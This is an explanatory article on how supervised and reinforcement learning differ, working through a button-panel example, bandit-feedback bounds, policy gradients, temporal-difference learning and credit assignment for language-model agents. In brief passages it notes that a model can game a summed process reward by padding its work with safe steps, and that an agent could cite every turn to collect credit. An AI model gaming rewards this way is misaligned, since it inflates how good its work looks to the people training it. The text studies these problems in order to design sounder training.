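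A network can solve some training tasks without learning anything about the data. One way to train a network on images is to show it two distorted versions of the same photograph, such as a car seen from slightly different positions, and adjust the parameters until the two outputs agree. LeCun and Misra point out that a network can do this perfectly by ignoring its input and always producing the same output, a failure called collapse. One way to prevent collapse is to also require different outputs for different photographs, a requirement that engineers have to add because the photographs don't contain it.

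An instructor who tells a program which button to press for each light has to know the answers, while an engineer who tells it to predict the next light chooses the question but doesn't need to know the answers. Negrinho concludes that there is no such thing as unsupervised learning, because everything that steers a model is supervision, including the existence of the data. This goes too far, because if every influence counts as supervision, the word no longer distinguishes giving a model the answers from picking its loss function.

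The panel supplies only a series of flashes, so it is not an external teacher. A flash becomes the correct answer to a prediction only because the task generator pairs it with the flash before. An autonomous agent can carry its own task generator, so new targets will keep arriving after the designer leaves, for as long as the lights keep flashing. Self-supervised learning is therefore compatible with Gros's demand for online learning, but pre-training as engineers usually practise it is not, because they select the text, run the training and then stop it. Dupoux and colleagues complain that a model learns essentially nothing once it is in use.

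### What watching leaves out

A passive learner cannot seek out the examples it needs. If the seventh light comes on once in a thousand flashes, the agent waits an average of a thousand flashes for each new example of what follows it. Dupoux and colleagues note that purely observational systems have no built-in way to choose what data to acquire next.

They also struggle to separate correlation from causation. Suppose the skilled operator's log records the buttons and the results, but not the lights the operator used to choose the correct button. Every press in the log is correct, so a model trained on it will predict success after any button, and it will be right for every press in the log. But if the agent relies on this prediction and presses a button at random, it will succeed one time in seven.

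A few presses would correct the mistake, but more data of the same kind would not. Dupoux and colleagues therefore want to combine learning from observation with learning from action. Observers can sometimes learn from the results of other people's actions instead. Many texts report what happened when somebody tried something, and a language model can learn about cause and effect from them without doing any experiments.

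Reports of this kind, however, cannot cover the effects of the learner's own behaviour, because people wrote them before the learner acted. A language model in pre-training predicts the next word of a finished document, and its predictions do not change how the document continues. When the model later generates text, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and readers react to what it wrote, but pre-training gave it no feedback on either effect.

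## Reinforcement learning: a judgement instead of an answer

Feedback in reinforcement learning is evaluative, so a reward of 0 for one button rules out that button and leaves the other six possible. Because the panel returns a reward after every press, it separates the difficulty of learning without answers from the difficulty of learning from delayed rewards.

Some feedback falls between a judgement and an answer. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, describe a child learning to throw a ball to a parent. Whether the ball arrives is a judgement, but where it lands also shows whether the throw went too far left or right, which helps the child correct the next one. The panel would give similar feedback if a sign reading "higher" or "lower" lit up after each wrong press.

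### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the agent starts with no information about which buttons are right and sees each light as often as it needs. We can calculate how many wrong presses it will make, on average, before it has learned all seven buttons.

If an instructor names the right button after each press, the agent can press the wrong button only the first time each light comes on. It does so with probability 6/7, so it makes 6 mistakes on average over the seven lights.

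If the agent gets only a 1 or a 0, it can cross off each button that fails and guess among the rest. It is equally likely to find the right button on any try from the first to the seventh, so it is equally likely to make any number of mistakes from 0 to 6. The average is 3 mistakes per light, or 21 in all.

An agent that changes only after a success makes more mistakes with the same feedback. It keeps guessing among all seven buttons until one works. Its expected number of mistakes on a light, *m*, satisfies *m* = (6/7)(1 + *m*), because each guess has a 6/7 chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess adds one mistake and leaves the agent where it started. This gives *m* = 6, or an average of 42 mistakes across all the lights.

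| Feedback, and what the agent does with it | Expected mistakes per light | All seven lights |
|---|---|---|
| The right button | 6/7 | 6 |
| "Higher" or "lower"; halves the range each time | 10/7 | 10 |
| Right or wrong; crosses off failures | 3 | 21 |
| Right or wrong; changes only after success | 6 | 42 |

So half of the 42 mistakes are due to the agent's learning rule, not the feedback. An agent that crosses off failures also makes at most six mistakes per light. The agent that changes only after success has no such limit, and makes twenty or more mistakes on about one light in 22.

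No method can guarantee fewer than 21 mistakes for every arrangement. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) gives a lower bound of (*K* − 1)*n*/2 mistakes for *n* unrelated inputs with *K* possible labels each, which is 21 when *n* and *K* are both seven. An agent that is told the answers makes (*K* − 1)/*K* mistakes per input, so for unrelated inputs, not being told them multiplies the mistakes by *K*/2.

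With two buttons, that factor is 1 and the gap disappears, because "wrong" identifies the other button as the right one, as in Widrow's blackjack procedure. This holds only if the agent learns from its failures. An agent that changes only after success still averages one mistake per light instead of half of one.

### When the inputs are related

Most learning problems are easier than the panel, because the answer for one input gives some information about the others. Suppose every light's button is the light's own number plus a fixed shift, starting again from one after seven. Only seven arrangements are now possible, and finding one right button reveals the rest. An agent that gets answers makes an average of 6/7 of a mistake in total, while one that gets verdicts makes 3. Both numbers are a seventh of what they were, so the ratio is still 3.5.

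Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, proved a limit on how much less useful verdicts can be than answers, however intricate the relation between the inputs. Theorists call right-or-wrong feedback "bandit feedback", after the one-armed bandits in casinos, where a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays. For any set of possible rules, the paper compares the lowest expected number of mistakes a learner can guarantee on the worst sequence of inputs under each kind of feedback. Right-or-wrong feedback multiplies that number by at most a constant times *K*. The result is tight, since for every *K* some sets of rules lead to an increase that large.

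The proof begins with a learner that needs answers and makes at most *m* mistakes with them. To use it without answers, run a copy, and whenever a verdict shows that the copy was wrong, replace it with several copies that each treat a different label as the answer. One line of copies always happens to receive the true answers, and it makes at most *m* mistakes. There are at most *K*^*m* copies altogether, so the task becomes one of choosing among advisers. Filmus and colleagues show that if the best of *N* advisers errs at most *r* times, a learner can keep its own mistakes to the order of *K*(log_*K* *N* + *r*). Putting in *N* = *K*^*m* and *r* = *m* gives 2*Km*, which is *m* multiplied by a constant times *K*. (For the seven unrelated lights, *m* is 7 and the number of copies is 7⁷, the same as the number of arrangements.)

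The guarantee requires a learner that can choose at random. A deterministic learner may make more mistakes, by an extra factor of log *K*, because an adversary can predict its guesses and make them wrong. Daniely and Halbertal had already shown that learning from judgements instead of answers multiplies the number of mistakes by at most 8*K* log *K*.

All of this assumes that some available rule is always right. If none is, theorists count regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule. Daniely and Halbertal found that the price then grows only with about the square root of *K*. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, found that it sometimes disappears. With *N* possible rules and *T* trials, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee is the smaller of

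*N* + √*T* and √(*KT*)

It is about √*T* with full answers. When there are few rules, the lack of answers therefore adds a single term, *N*, which becomes negligible over a long run.

Suppose a program sorts a million photographs into 10,000 categories, and a person tells it only whether each guess was right. Then √*T* is 1,000 and √(*KT*) is 100,000. If the program is choosing among 1,000 possible rules, its regret is on the order of 2,000, close to what it would be with full answers. With more than 100,000 rules, its regret may be on the order of 100,000. A large neural network can represent far more rules than that, so this exception doesn't guarantee it a lower regret.

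### How much information a reward carries

Bits give another measure of the difference. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. When seven buttons are equally likely, naming the right one provides log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. A reward of 1 is just as informative, but a random guess earns it only one time in seven. A reward of 0 removes one candidate out of seven, which is worth log₂(7/6), or about 0.22 bits. The average is

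(1/7) × 2.81 + (6/7) × 0.22 ≈ 0.59 bits

The verdicts become more informative as the agent rules out buttons. When two buttons are left, a verdict gives the agent one bit of information, as much as the answer would.

The difference is far larger for language models, because they choose from so many tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the most a model can learn from each token at 16 bits early in pre-training and about 3 bits for most of it, because text becomes fairly predictable once the model has seen a lot of it. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and then get a single judgement on the whole answer.

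*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI developer Thinking Machines, tested one consequence of this. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a trained network's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The paper argued that supervised learning supplies a number of bits proportional to the length of a text, while a policy gradient, the usual reinforcement learning method for language models, supplies a roughly constant number per attempt. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run could teach the model at most about 320,000 bits, and even the smallest version of LoRA had about 3 million parameters to store them in.

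That smallest version did learn as well as a network with all its weights trained, whereas in supervised training, small versions fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. The result fits the argument, but it does not measure how many bits the model absorbed. Another possible explanation is that the model already had most of the ability and needed only a small adjustment.

Rewards carry little information, yet reinforcement learning can produce large gains in language models in as few as ten training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, suggests that nearly all the bits in pre-training concern things irrelevant to any particular task, such as the exact wording of a sentence, whereas the single bit in a reward concerns success at the task itself. A few such bits can then change a capable model a great deal. But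 they cannot teach a language from scratch, which takes far more bits than rewards can supply.

### From a reward to a change in the policy

A table of crossed-off buttons is useless for a task with billions of possible actions. The policy gradient instead adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Take the agent whose scores *h* set its probabilities π through the softmax. Its expected reward for the light that is on is

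*J* = Σ π(*b*)*r*(*b*)

where *r*(*b*) is the reward for button *b*. Raising the score of one button makes that button more likely and every other button less likely. Working out the slope of *J* for the score of any button *c* gives

∂*J*/∂*h*(*c*) = π(*c*)(*r*(*c*) − *J*)

The agent should therefore raise the scores of buttons that pay more than its current average and lower the rest. It cannot calculate this slope, because it doesn't know what the untried buttons pay, but it can estimate the slope from a single press. After pressing *b* and receiving a reward *r*, it makes the changes

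Δ*h*(*b*) = α*r*(1 − π(*b*)) for the button it pressed, and
Δ*h*(*c*) = −α*r*π(*c*) for each of the others.

If we average these changes over the buttons the agent might have pressed, weighting each button by the agent's probability of pressing it, we get exactly α times the slope.

If the reward is 1 for the right button and 0 for any other, a wrong press changes nothing, and a right press changes the scores exactly as an instructor's answer would, because the button pressed is the correct one. A right press occurs with probability π(*k*), where *k* is the right button, so the average step is the supervised step multiplied by π(*k*). At the start, when π(*k*) is 1/7, an instructor's answer raises the right button's score by 6/7 of α, while a press raises it by an average of 6/49 of α.

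That multiplier favours learners that start out competent. The table shows the effect with α = 1.

| Chance of being right | Rise in the right score after an answer | Average rise after a reward | Average bits in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 7 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

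Showing a learner the correct answer has the largest effect when the learner is nearly always wrong, which is also when a reward has almost no effect. An agent with a one in 100,000 chance of answering correctly will fail 99,999 times on average before its scores change at all. Once it is right nine times in ten, it learns almost as fast from rewards as from answers.

Learning nothing from a failure may seem wasteful. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline *v*, an estimate of the reward the agent normally gets, and use *r* − *v* in place of *r* in the update. If *v* is 1/7 at the start, a wrong press lowers the score of the button pressed and slightly raises the other six, including the right one. A right press now raises the right button's score by 36/49 instead of 42/49, and a wrong press raises it by 1/49. The average increase per press is still 6/49.

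Subtracting the same baseline from every reward doesn't change the average step, as long as the agent chooses the buttons from its own policy. It makes individual steps less erratic, which can help a lot in practice, but it doesn't speed up a beginner's average progress.

Thinking Machines used the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem as the baseline, and subtracted it from each attempt's reward. If all 32 attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average and the model does not change. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of success on each attempt, only about one group in 3,100 would contain a success.

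Developers therefore use other training to make success reasonably common before they introduce rewards. The speculative essay describes "mid-training", a stage between general pre-training and reinforcement learning in which a language model learns to predict text that resembles the task, such as records of multi-step work. The model first learns the skill from given targets, and rewards then make it use that skill more often.

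### Converting one kind of learning into the other

Since a correct press produces the same update as an answer, an agent should be able to do reinforcement learning by imitation. It records its presses, discards the failures and trains on the remaining pairs of light and button as if an instructor had supplied them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a more general version, reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning, in which each successful example counts in proportion to its reward. (Fine-tuning is further training after a model's main training.) Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is the special case in which every example has a reward of 1 and comes from a fixed source.

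Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show why this works. Suppose the policy that produced the presses was right with probability *q*, and the policy in training is right with probability *p*. Any positive number *u* is at least 1 + log *u*, so putting *p*/*q* for *u* gives

*p* ≥ *q*(1 + log(*p*/*q*))

On the right-hand side, training can change only log *p*, and imitating the successful presses increases it. Imitation therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate.

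The floor falls further below the true success rate as the new policy moves away from the one that produced the presses. If random guessing produced them, *q* is 1/7, and the floor starts out equal to the true success rate. When the agent is right half the time, the floor is 0.32, and when it is always right, the floor is 0.42. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in language models, where the bound gets looser as the model moves away from the policy that produced its data.

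Qin and Springenberg correct this by weighting each example by how much more likely the current model is to produce it than the old one was. On the panel, that weight is *p*/*q*. The slope of the floor is *q*/*p*, so multiplying it by the weight gives 1, the slope of the success rate itself. In practice the weights can become extreme. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which used the method for comparison, followed the original settings and kept the weights between 0.2 and 1.8.

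The conversion also casts doubt on part of the speculative essay's explanation, which is that imitating its own successful answers improves a model less than policy gradients do because imitation trains every token, including irrelevant ones. A plain policy gradient also raises the probability of every token in a successful answer, and with a reward of 1 or 0, no baseline and fresh attempts, the two methods make identical updates. Any advantage must come from elsewhere, and the baseline is a good candidate. If wording is equally common in right and wrong answers, a policy gradient with a baseline makes it more likely after some attempts and less likely after others, while imitating only successes always makes it more likely. Stale data may also matter, if the model trains for a long time on answers that an earlier version of it wrote.

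### Making supervised learning resemble reinforcement learning

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the conversion in the opposite direction, writing the supervised update as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 for matching the given answer, divided by the model's probability of producing that answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues regard the division as a fault, because it gives very large weights to answers that the model is unlikely to produce. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, removes it by multiplying each token's loss by that token's current probability. For the agent at the panel, the resulting update equals the average policy-gradient step, and the agent can compute it from an instructor's answer without pressing anything.

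The diagnosis is less convincing than the derivation. The division only compensates for how rarely the model would have found the answer by itself, and on the panel no score moves by more than α after an answer, however unlikely the answer was. Still, training with the method on 100,000 worked problems raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model built for mathematics, from 15.9% to 31.6% across five tests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 18.0%.

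A learner that gives little weight to unlikely answers should have more trouble learning new facts. Zhu and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, on 10,000 medical questions. Its average score rose from 31.4% to 33.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 29.2% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. With 100,000 questions, however, Dynamic Fine-Tuning scored higher, at 38.1% compared with 35.7%, so unfamiliar material seems to slow the method down without making it useless. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model raised the score to 42.0% with only 10,000 questions.

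*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same comparison but makes nearly the opposite correction to that of Wu and colleagues, who give the most weight to tokens that the model already finds likely. It treats supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 and a baseline of zero, then replaces the zero with the model's current probability of success on the question. The weight on each example becomes one minus that probability, so the hardest questions count the most.

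Both corrections make supervised learning more like reinforcement learning in some respect, so that resemblance is no basis for choosing between them. A baseline also has a different effect here than at the panel. It leaves the average step unchanged only when the learner samples its own actions, including the failures. A set of correct answers has no failures to balance the successes, so the baseline changes what the model learns.

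### Algorithms or sources of information?

These conversions blur the line between supervised and reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg call fine-tuning on curated data reinforcement learning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, holds that fitting a policy to labelled actions is still supervised learning, even when the policy collected the actions itself. Each is right about something different, as we can see from a single line in a training log.

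Suppose the log contains the entry "light three, button five". An operator who knew the panel may have written it. Or the agent may have pressed buttons two, six and one without success, then five, and a program then deleted the failures. The imitation algorithm makes the same update in both cases. But only the operator gave the agent an answer. When the agent tried the buttons itself, it received three zeros and a one from the panel, and it had to make three mistakes to get its label.

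The case in which the agent found the button by trial counts as reinforcement learning if the term names a source of information, but neither case counts if it names a kind of algorithm. Dynamic Fine-Tuning qualifies by algorithm but not by source, because its average step comes from reinforcement learning while its information comes from a teacher. The source is the better criterion for deciding where a learner's training signal comes from. The number of mistakes also depends on the source, because no change of algorithm lets an agent that gets only verdicts on seven unrelated lights make as few mistakes as one that gets answers.

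Rosenstein and Barto take a similar view, which they credit to Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart: the two kinds of learning differ less in their algorithms than in the problems they solve, and the distinguishing feature is whether the feedback evaluates an action or gives an error. They also built a learner that uses both in one update. Leaving out the learning rate and the slope of the policy, its parameters change in proportion to

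λδ*e* + (1 − λ)(*a*_S − *a*)

Here *a* is the learner's action, *a*_S is the supervisor's, and *e* is a random variation the learner tries. δ is positive when things go better than a critic predicted and negative when they go worse. When λ is 0, the learner only copies the supervisor, and when λ is 1, it learns only from the evaluation of its own variations.

Rosenstein and Barto had a learner steer a simulated ship through a water current to a goal. The supervisor was a simple program that ignored the current and always pointed the ship straight at the goal. Its route took 1,111 seconds, while the best possible route takes 536.6. They found the task virtually impossible to learn from rewards alone. With the supervisor in control at first, the ship reached the goal on the first trial, and λ then rose as the learner gained experience of each stretch of water. Perfect imitation of the supervisor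 would still have taken 1,111 seconds, but the rewards, a penalty of 1 for each time step, moved the learner towards the faster route, which the supervisor had never shown it.

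## Delayed results and the assignment of credit

The ship in Rosenstein and Barto's simulation lost one point per time step whichever way it steered, so no single penalty showed whether a turn had been good. A good turn only reduced the number of penalties still to come. Board games are a purer case of this problem, because the players receive no score until the game ends. Someone who loses after forty moves cannot tell from the result which move lost the game.

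Gros calls the problem of assigning credit for delayed results a fundamental dilemma for any cognitive system. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called it the credit-assignment problem in 1961. Minsky asked whether, if a win depends on a million decisions, each can get a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works only when the decisions are largely independent, and that machines built on that assumption are weak at solving problems.

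An early program-writing program by R. M. Friedberg shows that giving every instruction equal credit can work badly. It ran random programs of 64 instructions, and after each success it made the instructions in that program more likely to appear again. It solved some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times as long as pure guessing would have. Minsky's explanation was that an instruction is rarely useful alone, so the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions.

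### When seven presses share one result

Suppose each light now comes on once per round, and the panel shows only the total number of correct presses, after the seventh press. An agent that guesses at random averages a total of 1. The total averages 1.86 when its press for the third light is right and 0.86 when that press is wrong. The difference is 1, just as it was with immediate feedback, but the other six presses now add random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.86.

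The agent can average this noise away. After it tries a button sixteen times, the standard error of that button's average total is about 0.21, so the right button will usually stand out. But trying all seven buttons sixteen times each takes 112 rounds, whereas an agent with immediate verdicts can work out every button in six rounds.

A more systematic agent would change one press at a time, so any change in the total would be due to that press. It could find all seven buttons in at most 36 rounds. This only works because the agent can recreate the same conditions and because the lights are independent. If the panel returned 1 only when all seven presses were right, the agent would usually learn nothing from changing one press, and a random guesser would succeed on average once in 823,543 rounds.

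### Returns and discounting

A reinforcement learner tries to get a large return, which is the sum of its rewards from a given moment onward. Rao, in *RL Prediction Chapter*, defines the return after time *t* as

*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*R*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₃ + … = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*G*ₜ₊₁

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1, all rewards count equally, which suits a game that is sure to end. With the same γ, an agent that never stops could collect an infinite total under many different policies, so the totals couldn't be used to choose between them. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to only 10.

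Discounting also limits how far back credit can reach. With γ at 0.9, delaying a win by forty steps multiplies its value by 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015, so the early moves of a long game get little credit for it. With γ at 0.99, the same delay multiplies the value by 0.67. The designer usually chooses γ, which determines how much weight the agent gives to delayed rewards.

### Learning from the next prediction

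An agent can deal with a late reward by learning to predict it. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. Suppose an agent always passes through three states, A, B and C, in that order, and gets a reward of 1 after C. All three values start at 0, there is no discounting, and the step size α is 0.5.

The agent could wait until the end of the run and move each value towards the return that actually followed:

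*V*(*S*ₜ) ← *V*(*S*ₜ) + α[*G*ₜ − *V*(*S*ₜ)]

This is the Monte Carlo method, which Rao describes as supervised learning with the states as inputs and the returns as targets. After one run, all three values are 0.5.

Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end. As *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a set of notes on Sutton and Barto's textbook, explains, its simplest version replaces the final return with the next reward plus the value of the next state:

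*V*(*S*ₜ) ← *V*(*S*ₜ) + α[*R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*(*S*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*S*ₜ)]

In the first run, the steps from A to B and from B to C change nothing, because neither brings a reward and the values of B and C are still 0. C is followed by a reward, so its value rises to 0.5. In the second run, B moves halfway towards C's 0.5 and reaches 0.25, while C rises to 0.75. A first changes in the third run, when it moves halfway towards B's 0.25. After that run, the values of A, B and C are 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875.

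The effect of the reward therefore moves back one state per run, so in a chain of forty states the first state's value would not change until the fortieth run. But when outcomes vary, the values of the earlier states fluctuate less than they do under Monte Carlo learning. Suppose the reward after C is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so that every state is really worth 0.5. With the same step size, the Monte Carlo values keep fluctuating, each with a long-run standard deviation of about 0.29. Under temporal-difference learning, C's value fluctuates just as much, but the standard deviation falls to 0.22 for B and 0.18 for A. B's value fluctuates less because its target is C's value, which already averages over many earlier runs.

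The two methods can even change an estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a chess player tries a new opening, which it provisionally values at 0.5, and reaches a familiar position from which it has won only one game in ten. Then the opponent blunders and the player wins. The Monte Carlo method raises the opening's value to 0.75 because of the win. Temporal-difference learning lowers it to 0.3 because the opening led to a bad position. Lowering the value is better if the old estimate of the position is sound, but if that estimate is wrong, temporal-difference learning carries the error into the opening's value.

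The quantity in the square brackets of the temporal-difference formula is the prediction error, and it can also guide the choice of actions. If a player's estimated chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3 after a move and the reply, the error is −0.5, and a policy gradient can penalise the move with that number instead of the eventual result. Arthur Samuel's early checkers program used a related idea. It compared its evaluation of a position with a prediction based on looking several moves ahead, and the difference gave it something to learn from at every move. (The targets come partly from the learner's own predictions, a practice known as bootstrapping.)

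### Eligibility traces

An eligibility trace connects the two methods. It is a temporary record of how recently the agent used a weight, and it determines how much of the next prediction error is assigned to that weight. *Eligibility traces* (2019) describes it as a short-term memory alongside the long-term memory in the weights. When a weight contributes to a prediction, its trace jumps up and then fades. If a prediction error occurs before the trace has faded completely, the weight changes.

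In the chain, a state's trace rises to 1 when the agent visits it and shrinks by a factor of γλ at each later step, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. This λ is unrelated to the one in Rosenstein and Barto's update. Each prediction error changes every state's value by α times the error times that state's trace. With λ at 0.5, the traces of A, B and C are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 when the first reward arrives. The error is 1, so the three values rise by 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5.

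| Values of A, B and C | λ = 0 (one-step temporal-difference) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 (Monte Carlo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.31, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.125, 0.5, 0.875 | 0.5, 0.69, 0.875 | 0.875, 0.875, 0.875 |

According to *Eligibility traces*, intermediate methods often do better than either extreme. Traces also allow something close to Monte Carlo learning in a task that has no end, which matters for an agent that has to learn while it runs. Each parameter has a fading summary of its part in recent events, so the agent doesn't need to store a whole history and wait for a final result.

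A synapse could carry such a summary too. It would need a chemical change to mark it as recently active, and a later signal to turn that mark into a lasting change in strength. In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found evidence for this in slices of mouse brain. They activated single synapses in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, and released dopamine at different delays. The dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry the synapses, grew only if the dopamine arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the activity.

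Some synaptic marks last much longer. In 1997 Uwe Frey and Richard Morris showed in rat hippocampus that weak stimulation, which normally strengthens a synapse only briefly, has a lasting effect if strong stimulation reaches the same neurons by another route. They concluded that the weakly stimulated synapse carries a tag, which fades in less than three hours and captures the proteins that lasting change requires. This is weaker evidence for credit assignment, because the strong stimulation was not a reward and had nothing to do with whether an action had succeeded. (Chialvo and Bak conjectured a tag that would let a later signal find the synapses responsible for a mistake.)

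The dopamine window matches an eligibility trace better, but at two seconds it is too short to link an opening move to the end of a chess game. An animal needs an additional mechanism to learn over longer delays, and learned predictions could help. Once the animal has learned that a situation predicts food, reaching that situation can produce a prediction error within seconds of the action that led to it, even if the food comes much later.

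### Training language models on final answers

Developers often train language models with a much cruder form of credit. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same question several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts a baseline, the group's average reward, as Thinking Machines did, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every token in a correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets about −0.58. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, gives a version without the division, in which the numbers are +0.75 and −0.25.

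If a wrong attempt contains nineteen sound steps and one slip in arithmetic, all twenty get −0.58. But the same step may appear in several attempts, and its scores add up. A step that appears in both correct attempts and two of the wrong ones gets a total of about +2.31. A step that appears in all eight gets zero, and a slip that appears only in three wrong attempts gets −1.73. Comparing attempts therefore helps assign credit to individual steps, much as averaging does when the panel reports only totals.

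The method depends on steps recurring, which becomes less likely as attempts get longer. Zhang puts the length of an attempt at about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem and more than 30,000 for a hard one. Agent tasks, in which a model searches the web or edits software, usually take 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Zhang estimates at one point that the signal for each action is about a hundred times noisier over a hundred turns than over one, but says elsewhere that length alone does not determine any such multiplier. The second claim is more plausible, since a hundred mostly routine turns may contain only a few real choices.

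Some evidence suggests that the problem is practical as well as theoretical. Zhang reports that agents trained with one reward per task in a system called RAGEN fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions.

### Trying the rest of the answer again

One solution is to estimate the value of each point in an attempt by continuing from it several times. VinePPO, a 2025 method for mathematical reasoning, has the model finish a solution *K* times from an intermediate point and uses the share of correct results as that point's value. If six of eight continuations succeed from just before a step but only one of eight from just after it, that step is probably the mistake. According to Zhang, VinePPO did better than its baselines on two sets of mathematics problems, but the extra continuations require a lot of computation.

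Another approach is to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. PURE, another method from 2025, shows that adding up these scores is risky. Suppose one solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and another has two steps that each score 0.8. The sum favours the longer solution by 2.8 to 1.6, although one of its steps is almost certainly wrong. A model can exploit this by padding its work with safe steps. PURE uses the lowest future score instead, which here favours the shorter solution by 0.8 to 0.1.

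Continuing from an intermediate point is much harder once an agent has acted on the world. The model can reread the earlier text, but a website may have changed, or the agent may have deleted a file. AgentPRM, a 2025 method for agents, therefore estimates the value of each turn by temporal-difference learning. Zhang reports that it needed about an eighth as much data as training on repeated continuations. An animal can also learn by temporal differences, although it can never return to an earlier moment and act differently.

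The alternative is to work out from the record alone which actions mattered, but a record may not contain enough information. Zhang gives a short proof. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines which of two buttons an agent presses, and every press gets a reward. In one possible world, the left button always works and the right one works only when the coin selects it. In another, the buttons' roles are reversed. The record of presses and rewards is the same in both cases, even though which button is better depends on the world. As with the operator's log, telling the worlds apart would require presses chosen without regard to the hidden cause.

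The same objection applies when developers use a language model to judge which turns helped in a finished task. HCAPO, a 2026 method, has a model consider alternatives to each turn. Its judgements may improve training, but they reflect the model's predictions of what would have happened. Because the model is also given the outcome, it can rate a lucky guess as a good decision.

### Letting the agent point to its own useful turns

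*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) combined an agent's own judgement with a comparison between attempts. The agents answered difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. Whenever the record of an attempt grew too long, the agent replaced it with a summary and cited the earlier turns that had supplied important evidence. These citations were a first guess at which turns deserved credit.

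An agent could undermine this by citing every turn, so the method checks each citation against the other attempts at the same question. Turns from different attempts match if, for instance, their searches return largely the same documents. In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets extra credit. It gets more if at least two successful attempts cite a matching turn and no failed attempt does, and it loses the extra credit if a failed attempt also cites one. In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets a heavier penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a matching turn. Uncited turns keep the ordinary credit from GRPO.

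Yin and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 language model on 747 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step search, and tested them on another 83. The comparison includes SUPO, which uses summaries but gives all tokens the same credit, and ECHO, which credits turns that the agent selects in successful attempts. A separate model judged the answers.

| Training method | Correct, 32-billion-parameter model | Correct, 8-billion-parameter model |
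|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| SUPO | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| ECHO | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 38.6% | 32.5% |
| Self-Credit without extra penalties for repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |

The summaries account for part of the gain over GRPO, so SUPO is the fairer comparison for measuring the effect of better credit. Self-Credit still leads SUPO by 10.1 and 8.5 percentage points. The test has only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's 5.6-point lead over ECHO with the larger model amounts to fewer than five questions, although the results are averages over three training runs.

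The penalties mattered most. When Yin and colleagues dropped the comparison between attempts and rewarded every cited turn in a successful attempt, the larger model scored 41.0%. When they kept the comparison but removed the extra penalties, the score was lower, at 34.9%. Without the penalties, the smaller model searched too much and did not learn to commit to an answer. Extra credit for useful-looking turns apparently encourages an agent to produce more of them, whether or not it needs them.

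Assigning credit more finely can also make an agent worse. GiGPO, a 2025 method, compares actions taken in matching situations across different attempts, and Zhang reports gains over GRPO in a simulated household and an online shop. Yin and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with GiGPO and tested it on GAIA, a set of research questions. Training lowered the model's score from 23.4% to 13.3%, while GRPO raised it to 34.3% and Self-Credit to 39.2%. Finer credit assignment needs a reliable way to decide which actions are comparable, and a method that works in an online shop may fail on the open web.

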